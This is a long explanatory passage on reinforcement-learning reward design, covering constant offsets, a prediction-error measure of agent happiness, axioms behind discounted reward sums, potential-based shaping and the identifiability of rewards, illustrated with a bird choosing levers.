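To measure the effect of a constant on larger problems, Wan and colleagues ran each of four well-known algorithms ten times on each of 15 simulated robot tasks, for three million steps per run. They then repeated the experiment with 100 added to every reward. In these tasks, a robot that fell or got stuck was at most restarted, and later rewards still counted, so the constant did not change which policy was best. The researchers scored each agent by how much more it earned than a robot moving at random, after subtracting the added 100.

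The scores fell in 59 of the 60 combinations. For the humanoid robot with automatic restarts, three of the algorithms lost more than 100 per cent of their advantage, so they did worse than random movement. The fourth lost 46 per cent. Successful agents in the walking tasks typically earned between 4 and 13 per step, so the shift was very large, and smaller constants would probably do less damage. Subtracting 100 had similar effects.

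Reward centering completely removed the harm from the added constant but was less effective against the harm from a high discount factor (γ). In smaller tasks, Naik and his co-authors had found that centred agents could use a γ very close to 1 without losing performance. In the robot tasks, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 still made many centred agents worse, although by much less than without centering. The offset is evidently only part of the reason distant rewards are hard to learn from.

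### Prediction errors and an agent's happiness

A simple way to estimate the average reward is to keep a running average. If an agent explores by trying inferior actions, however, this gives the average for its exploratory behaviour, which may differ from that of the policy it is trying to learn. Naik and his co-authors therefore prefer to update the average using the *prediction error*, also called the temporal difference error:

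δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h)

Here V(h) is the agent's estimate of its future rewards before the step, r is the reward it receives, and V(h′) is its estimate afterwards. The error is positive if things turn out better than the agent expected.

In an endless interaction, a constant cancels out of this error. If we add d to every reward and the agent learns the new values, each value rises by d/(1 − γ). The new error is

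r + d + γ(V(h′) + d/(1 − γ)) − (V(h) + d/(1 − γ)) = δ + d − (1 − γ) · d/(1 − γ) = δ

For example, suppose a bird always uses lever 1, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 when it gets seeds and 0 when it does not. It expects 0.9 per step, so V = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Its error is 1 + 8.1 − 9 = 0.1 with seeds and 0 + 8.1 − 9 = −0.9 without. If the rewards are 0 and −1 instead, V = −1, and the errors are again 0.1 and −0.9.

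Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose this error as a measure of how happy an agent is. They set aside whether the agent consciously experiences anything. They argue that reward alone can't be the right measure, partly because adding a constant to every reward would make an agent much happier or unhappier by that measure without changing its choices or its problem. They identify reward with pleasure instead, which can come with bad news. In one of their examples, a passenger on a plane gets a free drink just as she learns that the engines have failed.

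By this definition, an agent that knows its environment has an expected happiness of zero. For example, the bird on lever 1 has an expected error of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0, however much food it gets. An agent that knows the best policy's values but follows a worse policy is unhappy on average. A bird that uses lever 3 but compares its results with V = 9 has an expected error of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × (−0.9) = −0.6.

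A constant added to every reward cancels only once the agent has adjusted to it. If someone suddenly adds 1 to every reward, each prediction error is at first 1 higher, and the increase fades as the agent learns to expect more. Daswani and Leike compare this to the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after events such as a lottery win or an accident. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number still multiplies the errors, so the size of an error does not show which of two agents is happier.

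The evidence from human data is inconclusive. Daswani and Leike used a smartphone experiment in which more than 18,000 people chose between guaranteed payments and gambles and regularly rated their happiness. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.56 with happiness calculated from prediction errors, and 0.59 with a measure based on reward alone. The experiment could not distinguish the two measures well because the average payment was close to zero, which makes prediction errors and rewards similar. Daswani and Leike describe their theory as very preliminary and hope it will contribute to ethical standards for treating algorithms, if algorithms turn out to matter morally.

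Under their definition, adding a constant to the rewards still changes how an agent values its own end. Suppose the bird on lever 1 gets seeds just as it learns that the feeder is about to close for good, so that V(h′) = 0. With rewards of 1 and 0, its error is 1 + 0 − 9 = −8. With rewards of 0 and −1, its error is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. By this definition, the same news makes the bird miserable in the first case and happy in the second.

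## What a discounted sum assumes about preferences

In the examples so far, we started with a loss or a reward and calculated which lever the bird should choose. We can also start with the bird's preferences and ask whether any rewards have a discounted sum that leads to the same choices. For some preferences, no such rewards exist, even though the preferences seem coherent.

The preferences here are between gambles over histories. For example, the bird might compare one meal for certain with a gamble that gives ten meals with probability 0.1 and none otherwise. A reward function determines the answer to every such comparison, including many that its designer never thought about. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a designer assumes about preferences by using one.

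### Four axioms about gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theory of games influenced Wald, also showed when expected utility can represent an agent's preferences between gambles. The preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
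- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when the same chance of some third gamble C is mixed into both.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Independence is the least obvious assumption. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the feeder works today. The bird prefers lever 1 to lever 2 if the feeder works, and both levers are useless if it is broken. The bird should therefore prefer lever 1 before it knows how the coin landed, however biased the coin is.

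Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u over histories such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. We can multiply u by a positive number or add a constant to it without changing any preference.

This theorem treats every history as a separate item, so it doesn't relate the utility of two meals to that of one. It still gives us the history-dependent rewards described earlier, in which the reward for a step is the resulting change in utility:

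r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here t is one step, an action and the observation that follows, and h·t is the history h followed by t. If the bird's utility for n meals is √n, its first meal has a reward of 1, its second 0.41 and its third 0.32. The reward for seeds then depends on how many meals the bird has already had, so it has to count them.

### A fifth axiom about time

For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a further condition, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. It concerns what happens when we put a step t in front of a gamble. Let t·A be the gamble A with t added at the start. The idea is that t·A should be better than t·B by γ(t) times as much as A is better than B, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. Biased coins can express this without mentioning utilities, as they did earlier for the strength of a preference. With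 p = 1/(1 + γ(t)), the agent must be indifferent between these two mixtures:

p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A

If γ(t) = 1, then p = ½, and each side is a fair coin flip between A and B, with t in front of one of them. The agent experiences t with probability ½ either way, so the sides differ only in whether t delays A or B. The agent must be indifferent to that difference, however much better A is than B.

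To get from the axiom to a sum, let A be a single history h and let B be the empty history ε. The agent is then indifferent between p(t·h) + (1 − p)ε and p(t) + (1 − p)h, so the two mixtures have the same expected utility. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

We can add a constant to u so that u(ε) = 0. If we then define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the history that consists of t alone, we get

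u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying this formula again to h, and then to the rest of h, gives r(t₀) + γ(t₀)r(t₁) + γ(t₀)γ(t₁)r(t₂) and so on. If γ is the same at every step, this is the ordinary discounted sum, apart from the factor 1 − γ, which changes only the scale.

The converse also holds. If the formula holds for every history, then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = r(t) for every gamble A. The right-hand side does not depend on A, so the left-hand side is the same for any other gamble B, and rearranging gives the fifth axiom. Together, the two directions prove the *Markov Reward Theorem*: preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there are a reward and a discount, each depending only on the latest step, such that the expected discounted sum of rewards ranks all gambles as the agent does. Bowling and colleagues have also published the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

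### Discounts that vary from step to step

The theorem lets γ depend on the step, and some reasonable preferences require it to. Suppose each meal is worth half as much to the bird as the one before, and the bird does not care when its meals come. Its utility for n meals is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. One certain meal is worth 0.5, and a one-in-ten chance of ten meals is worth about 0.1, so the bird prefers the certain meal.

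These preferences satisfy all five axioms. The observation "seeds" has a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5, and "no seeds" has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, so each meal halves the weight of everything after it and an empty step changes nothing. A constant γ cannot represent these preferences, because "seeds, seeds" is worth 0.75, which requires γ = 0.5, whereas "no seeds, seeds" is worth 0.5, which requires γ = 1. Silviu Pitis argued in 2019 that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational.

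The bird whose utility is √n has similar tastes, but it breaks the fifth axiom. If seeds have a fixed reward, no single fixed discount can produce both the increase in utility from one meal to two and the increase from two to three.

| | One meal | Two meals | Three meals | γ needed for two meals | γ needed for three meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility 1 − 1/2ⁿ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
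| Utility √n | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

So whether a sum can express the bird's preferences may depend on the precise rate at which its appetite falls.

Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the rewards and discounts by asking for preferences. It uses break-even gambles to measure the utility of each step t, taken once and twice in a row, and then sets γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For seeds this gives 0.75/0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The formula fails for a step with zero utility, such as getting no seeds, but we can follow that step with a meal and get a discount of 0.5/0.5 = 1. The algorithm uses only very short histories, so it assumes that the axioms hold for longer ones.

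### Why the rewards have a fixed zero

We can add a constant to a utility function without changing the preferences it represents, but we can't do this with the rewards in the theorem, which are unique only up to a positive scale factor. The gambles include histories of different lengths, so adding a constant to every reward could reverse a preference between two gambles, as it did for the bird at the open window.

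Setting u(ε) = 0 is only a convention. If the empty history has the value b instead, every utility rises by b, so no preference changes. With a constant γ, the reward for each step then rises by (1 − γ)b, and a history of n steps gets an additional γⁿb when it ends. This final term equals the discounted sum of the increases that later steps would have added if the history had continued forever.

### Related axioms

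*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) derives almost the same formula, mainly from an axiom called *memorylessness*, which says that an agent's preference between two futures that start from the same state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The difference is that the multiplier on the future can be any positive number. A multiplier of 2, for example, could represent a bird whose eggs have just hatched, so that every later meal matters twice as much. Bowling and colleagues' axiom rules this out by keeping γ(t) at or below 1, but otherwise the two axioms are nearly equivalent.

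A stronger axiom, *additivity*, makes every multiplier 1, which gives an undiscounted sum. An even stronger axiom applies when only the first and last states matter, as in chess or tennis but not figure skating. The utility of a history is then φ(s′) − φ(s), where the function φ scores states, s is the first state and s′ is the last.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed a similar condition, called stationarity, in 1960. Under stationarity, if two sequences of outcomes start the same way, changing that shared start does not affect which sequence is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that earlier theories of this kind assumed that any outcome could occur at any date, whereas in most environments only some steps can follow a given step. They credit Pitis with first extending von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to sequential decisions in general. Pitis's axioms concern pairs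 of a state and a policy, while Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's concern histories.

The argument for memorylessness is that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. That doesn't follow. Nothing about the past helps to predict the next outcome of the bird's levers, but a bird that dislikes using the same lever twice in a row still needs to know which one it used last.

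### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues started from behaviour and asked whether a reward can express a given task. In one version of the question, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if it makes the acceptable policies equally good and better than all the others. They proved that for some tasks in some environments, no Markov reward does this.

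Their main example asks the agent to take different actions in two states. Suppose the bird alternates between two perches whatever it does, and each perch has a left lever and a right lever. The trainer wants the bird to use the left lever on one perch and the right lever on the other, but doesn't mind which way round. Let V(LR) be the total reward for always using left on the first perch and right on the second, and so on. Each total is a weighted sum of the reward for the lever on the first perch and the reward for the lever on the second, so

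V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR)

The trainer wants both totals on the left to be higher than both on the right, which is impossible.

Bowling and colleagues reply that this task breaks their fifth axiom. The trainer prefers the bird to switch levers each time, so the preference between left and right reverses depending on which lever the bird has just used. Under the axiom, u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], where t is an opening step and A and B are continuations. Since γ(t) is never negative, no opening step can reverse a preference between two continuations.

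The reply identifies the assumption that fails, but the task can still be reasonable, since a trainer might want to keep both kinds of lever from rusting. Tasks that no reward can express are also not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every condition some sets had no suitable reward. The share of tasks that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. For any particular task and finite environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that there is none. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments and no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer may have to know which environment the agent will be in.

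*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. This is stronger than the original result, and it is false for the bird's three levers if we consider only policies that always use the same lever. In that case, a reward of 1 for each acceptable lever and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable levers the trainer chooses.

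In another of the 2021 examples, the acceptable policy must take a specified action in each of two states, the one where the agent spends its life and one it never reaches. A policy that differs only in the unreachable state earns the same rewards, so no reward can favour one policy over the other. Bowling and colleagues reply that this task breaks their assumption that only the resulting histories matter. They also object to defining goals as lists of required behaviour, because an agent with such a list has nothing left to work out.

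This reply is convincing if the trainer cares only about what happens. If there is any chance of a fire, for instance, policies that differ in what the bird does during a fire lead to different histories, and the trainer can prefer one of them. But a trainer might also care about the bird's character and want a bird that *would* share its food, even if no other bird ever comes. The theorem does not cover this preference. Abel and Ho describe the assumption as one natural choice among several.

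Bowling and colleagues' method can also leave two policies unranked, because it ranks one above another only if its total reward stays ahead from some point onwards. Suppose that, without discounting, one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, while another earns 0.5 at the first step and nothing afterwards. The first policy's running total alternates between 1 and 0 and the second's stays at 0.5, so neither stays ahead. The agent's preferences between policies are therefore incomplete, even though its preferences between gambles are complete.

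### Limits and strict priorities

Designers often want an agent to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Suppose a bird can press a noisy lever, which gives three seeds and makes one unit of noise, or a quiet lever, which gives one seed and makes no noise. Its trainer wants it to get as many seeds as possible while keeping the expected noise at or below 0.5. The trainer prefers any option within the limit to any option outside it, and so prefers the quiet lever.

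If the levers work only when a fair coin lands heads, a plan to use the quiet lever gives 0.5 seeds on average and no noise. Using the noisy lever gives an average of 1.5 seeds and 0.5 units of noise, which is within the limit, so it is now the better plan. Giving both options the same chance of producing nothing has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

Continuity fails too. A 50% chance of each lever gives 2 seeds and 0.5 units of noise, which is better than a 50% chance of the noisy lever and a 50% chance of nothing. Using the noisy lever for certain is worse than both. Mixing the best of these options with any chance of the worst pushes the noise over the limit, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as the middle option. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives violate both axioms.

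The failure of independence also makes it hard for the bird to keep to a plan. Before the flip, it should plan to use the noisy lever if the levers work. Once it knows they work, using the noisy lever would break the limit. To carry out its plan, the bird has to take into account that the coin might have landed the other way. Bowling and colleagues find this requirement much harder to accept than giving up independence in the abstract. Their objection seems right for a single bird that has seen the coin land. It is weaker for a trainer with a thousand birds, who may well want to limit the average noise across all of them, including those whose levers were broken.

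*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) keeps independence and drops continuity. Melvin Hausner had shown in the 1950s that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers. The agent compares two lists by the first entry where they differ. The paper adds the fifth axiom with a constant γ and recovers the same formula, u(t·h) = r(t) + γu(h), with lists in place of single numbers. If it assumes memorylessness instead, the discount becomes a matrix.

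The main application of such preferences is to an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs everything else. Suppose the bird prefers many seeds to few, and either to being caught by a hawk. It would choose a few seeds in safety over many seeds with any chance of a hawk, and would choose the many seeds only if that chance were zero, so no level of risk makes the two options equally good. Shakerinava and colleagues show that the best policies for these preferences keep many convenient properties of ordinary optimal policies that the best policies for constrained objectives lack. The drawback is that the bird would give up every meal to reduce the risk of a hawk from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent. Since two actions seldom carry exactly the same risk, the seeds might almost never affect its choice.

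### Risk

Some agents care about the variance of their total reward as well as its average. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the agent maximises the average minus λ times the variance, the second policy is better whenever λ is above 2. The best choice then depends on the first reward, so no Markov reward can make this policy the optimal one.

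Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the earlier reward to the state. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan instead blame the independence axiom for excluding risk-sensitive goals. They cite choices devised by Maurice Allais in which many people violate this axiom.

Variance penalties violate independence. Suppose λ is 4. A certain total of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the agent prefers the certain total. Now suppose each option is replaced, with probability ½, by a total of 3. The first option becomes an even chance of 1 or 3, which scores 2 − 4 × 1 = −2. The second has an average of 2.25 and a variance of 0.6875, so it scores −0.5 and the agent now prefers it. No utility function, even one that depends on the whole history, can represent these preferences. Adding the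 first reward to the state can still produce the right behaviour in the earlier example, because a suitable reward can then favour choosing the opposite, but it cannot reproduce all the agent's comparisons between gambles.

But an agent can dislike risk without violating independence. The bird whose utility is √n for n meals prefers one certain meal to an even chance of two or none, and it breaks only the fifth axiom. The bird that values each meal at half the one before has the same preference without breaking any of the axioms.

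### Values that resist comparison

Completeness also excludes preferences that leave some options incomparable. *Three Dogmas* cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may be incomparable, such as happiness and justice, and mentions experiences that seem to share no common measure, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast.

Being unable to compare two things differs from being indifferent between them. A bird that is indifferent between feeding itself and feeding its chicks should prefer feeding the chicks if they would get one extra seed, but a bird that can't compare the two may still have no preference. Utilities can't represent this inability to compare, because if two options have equal utility, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. A reward function therefore always implies an exchange rate between the bird's meals and its chicks' meals.

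A single choice by the bird doesn't show that it has an exchange rate, because a bird that has to choose between options it can't compare may choose differently next time. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared. Abel and his co-authors recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals.

### Adding up moments in people

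Psychologists have applied a similar sum to human experience. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, define *instant utility*, or moment utility, as how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. *Total utility* is a score for a whole episode, such as a medical procedure, which they calculate from the instant utilities during it. Neither has to match what people choose. In one of their examples, a man with severe amnesia is indifferent between two toasters, although one gives him a painful shock, because he never remembers the shock.

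Their axioms resemble those for the bird. Adding a stretch of neutral feeling to an episode does not change its total utility, and feeling better at some moment never lowers it. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has higher total utility always improves the whole. These axioms imply that total utility is the integral over time of some function of instant utility. Neutral moments count as zero, so we can compare episodes of different lengths, as u(ε) = 0 lets us do for histories. The integral has no discounting because total utility is not judged from any particular date, so no moment is nearer than another.

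The last of these axioms looks false when applied to activities. Whether a strenuous walk is a better way to spend the afternoon than reading a book depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues answer that instant utility must already include such effects, since a tired person enjoys the walk less. This preserves the axiom, but only by moving the dependence on the past into the measurement of each moment, much as a history-dependent loss does.

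An earlier experiment tested whether people's choices fit such a sum. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed gradually to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied between students. Their discomfort, recorded with a dial on a scale from 0 to 14, was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by an average of 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds.

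The students then chose which trial to repeat. The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one plus more, so its total loss was higher, with or without discounting. Yet 22 of the 32 students chose it. Of the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the longer trial.

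Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge a past experience by roughly the average of its worst and last moments. If the discomfort was worst at 60 seconds, the short trial scores about 8.4 and the long one about 7.0. Preferences that follow this rule are not memoryless. For example, discomfort of 7 and then 1 scores 4, while discomfort of 3 and then 3 scores 3, so the first is worse. Adding a moment of 8 before both changes the scores to 4.5 and 5.5, which makes the second worse.

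These choices may not reveal what the students wanted. Kahneman and his co-authors regard the choice as a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had finished the first 60 seconds would turn down a towel to keep a hand in the water. When people compare such episodes side by side on paper, they almost always choose the shorter one. Bowling and colleagues similarly distinguish having a goal from the behaviour people show in pursuing it.

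Still, people may have good reason to care about how they will remember something. The 1997 paper reports a trial with 682 patients undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. For half of them, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer than necessary, which was uncomfortable but for many patients less painful than what came before. These patients later rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant, and the researchers hoped this would make people more willing to return for another examination. In a sum of momentary feelings, the extra minute only adds discomfort, unless the sum also includes the later benefits.

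*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. But *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) describes three experiments, with 988 people aged 2 to 97, that did not find the effect in simple pleasures such as receiving small gifts.

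### Adding the past to the state

Several of these preferences fail the fifth axiom because they depend on past information that the latest step doesn't include. The usual fix is to add that information to the observation or the state, as the coffee robot's automaton did. For the trainer with two perches, it is the previous lever. For the bird with utility √n, it is the number of meals so far, and for someone who follows the peak-end rule, it is the worst moment so far and the latest one. The change in utility at each step can then serve as a Markov reward.

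Recent work generalises this idea. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running quantity called a stock to the state. According to Abel and Ho, this lets an agent pursue goals such as keeping its total within a certain range. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the agent carries a summary of its history and updates it at every step. If one plan is at least as good as another after every possible next state, given the updated summary, it must be at least as good now. The agent's preferences can therefore depend on the past without leading it to abandon its plans.

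The main drawback of making a reward depend on history is the number of values to specify. With three levers and two outcomes, a Markov reward has six. If it also depends on the previous lever it has 18, and if it depends on the previous ten levers it has 354,294. Because of this growth, Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could reasonably learn rewards that depend on the whole history. Approximation can sometimes reduce the number. For example, a bird's meal count has no upper limit, but a bird with utility √n for n meals could stop counting at 10,000, when another meal adds only 0.005.

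The repair also makes the existence of a Markov reward less informative. If the state may contain the whole history, every preference that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms has a Markov reward. These preferences differ in how much of the past the agent has to keep. One lever is enough for the trainer with two perches, but another preference might depend on every detail of a long life.

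More memory does not help if a preference violates one of the first four axioms. The bird with the noise limit could remember the coin flip and keep to its plan to use the noisy lever. But its preferences would still depend on the probability of a history in which the levers never worked, so no reward for what actually happened could rank all its gambles correctly.

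## Different losses that produce the same behaviour

A bird that always steps on lever 1 might be minimising a loss of 0 for seeds and 1 for no seeds. Many other losses would make it choose the same lever, including some under which it dislikes seeds. An observer who knows everything the bird does can therefore rule out some losses but can't tell which of the remaining ones the bird is minimising. In an endless interaction, adding a constant to every loss or multiplying every loss by the same positive number never changes which policies are best. Several less obvious changes also leave the best policies the same.

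### Potential shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner, a practice called *reward shaping*, but these rewards can lead to unintended behaviour. Klassen's (2016) slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give the example of a program that was meant to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal but rode in circles, because it received a bonus for progress towards the goal and no penalty for moving away.

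Suppose the bird starts two hops from the feeder. Each hop has a loss of 1, because hopping yields no seeds, and at the feeder the bird uses lever 1, with an expected loss of 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the expected total loss is 0.271 for going straight to the feeder and 1 for hopping back and forth for ever. If we subtract 3 from the loss of every hop towards the feeder, the totals become −0.299 and −0.579, so hopping back and forth for ever now has the lower expected loss.

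Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a *potential*, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the loss at each step. Let Φ be the bird's distance from the feeder in hops. The table shows what this adds for a bird that turns back once on its way.

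| Step | Distance before and after | Added loss | Weight | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 → 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 1 | 1 → 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 → 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | 0.81 | −0.891 |
| 3 | 1 → 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.729 | −0.729 |

The last column adds up to −2. For a bird that goes straight to the feeder, the sum is −1.1 + 0.9 × (−1), which is also −2, so the detour gains nothing.

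To see why, write out the sum for any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with each sign and cancel, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). No policy can affect this term, because the bird doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount. Adding a constant c to every loss is a special case, in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

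Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. If the designer assumes nothing about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make an inferior policy look best.

Shaping can still change how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner that gets shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that gets the original rewards but starts with Φ added to its value estimates. The potential works as a first guess about which states are good. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that this guess helps only if it fits the learner's other starting estimates and the task's original rewards, and that adding a suitable constant to Φ can make it more effective.

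### Shaping when episodes end

If an episode stops after n steps, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't vanish unless the final state has a potential of zero. Suppose the bird starts one hop from the feeder and its episode ends after one hop. It can hop to the feeder, with a loss of 0.4, or to a berry bush two hops from the feeder, with a loss of 0.3. The bush is better without shaping, but shaping changes the feeder's loss to 0.4 + 0 − 1 = −0.6 and the bush's to 0.3 + 1.8 − 1 = 1.1, so the bird should now choose the feeder.

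*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) discusses Marek Grześ's 2017 remedy of setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The bush's loss is then 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7, and the bush is again the better choice.

If an agent earns a reward only at its goal, this remedy gives all failed episodes from the same start the same total, so the totals don't show how close the agent came. Cipollone and colleagues therefore keep the nonzero potentials and train two learners on the same experience. The first learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions. The second learns from the original rewards and provides the final policy, which converges to the best one for the original task as long as the first learner keeps trying every action.

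### Moving loss between outcomes

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe another change that leaves behaviour alone. When an action can lead to several next states, we can raise the reward for some and lower it for others, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. They call this *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. For the bird, the possible outcomes are "seeds" and "no seeds", and one redistribution of its loss is:

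| Lever | Probability of seeds | Loss after seeds | Loss after no seeds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1/9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.7 |

A bird with this loss would rather get no seeds, whichever lever it has just used. But its expected losses are the same as the hungry bird's, so the two birds rank all policies the same way, and we can never distinguish them by their choices among these levers.

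The difference appears if the levers change. Suppose lever 1 wears out and now gives seeds with probability 0.2. The hungry bird's expected loss on lever 1 rises to 0.8, so it should move to lever 2. The expected loss of the bird that dislikes seeds falls to about 0.02, so it should stay.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcomes have different probabilities in two environments, reward can be redistributed among those outcomes to give the action any expected reward in the second environment without making a difference in the first. A reward inferred from behaviour in a simulator may therefore be useless in the real world, even if the simulator is only slightly wrong.

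The result depends on letting the reward vary with both the action and its outcome. Suppose we know that the bird's loss depends only on the observation, with x for seeds and y for no seeds. Its expected losses on levers 1 and 2 then give 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, and the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Restricting the form of the loss can remove the ambiguity, but the restriction needs justification, since this one also rules out the possibility that the bird dislikes pulling a stiff lever.

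### What different kinds of evidence reveal

Skalse and his co-authors also worked out how much an observer could learn about a reward function from unlimited data in a single finite environment. Some of their results are:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Any reward that makes the same actions best |
| Choices of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often | Potential shaping and redistribution |
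| Preferences between gambles over complete histories | Positive scaling, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Exact total reward of each complete history | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of histories | Rewards for impossible steps |

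An agent's mistakes show how strong its preferences are. Suppose the hungry bird chooses each lever with a probability proportional to exp(−5x), where x is the lever's expected loss. It then uses lever 1 about 7.4 times as often as lever 2, and lever 2 about 2.7 times as often as lever 3. From these ratios, an observer who knows the formula can work out that the expected losses differ by 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. If the bird always chose lever 1, the observer would learn only that lever 1 is best. For the same reason, noisy comparisons reveal more about the strength of preferences than perfectly consistent ones do.

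The result for fragments assumes that people compare fragments of different lengths, including empty ones. Comparisons between fragments of equal length do not determine the constant, as Knox and colleagues found. The result also requires the model of the noise to be exactly right.

The remaining ambiguity is usually harmless if the aim is to compute a best policy for the same environment, because every reward that fits the evidence produces one. It matters more if the aim is to find out what someone wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this inference needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and that the usual models don't describe people well. For example, most assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk.

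Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that degenerate solutions are always available to a program that learns this model and the person's preferences together from behaviour, favouring simple explanations. For example, the bird on lever 1 may like seeds and choose well, or it may hate seeds and consistently choose the worst option. Both explanations fit everything it does and are about equally simple.

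### A loss that fits any policy

If the loss can depend on the whole history, we can find one that fits any behaviour at all, as long as it involves no randomness. Let π(h) be the action that a deterministic policy π takes after history h, and define

ℓ(h, a, o) = 0 if a = π(h), and 1 otherwise

An agent that follows π has a total loss of 0, the lowest possible. A policy with any chance of departing from π has a positive expected total loss. So π is optimal in every environment, even if π is "always step on lever 3". But no loss can make a random policy better than every deterministic policy.

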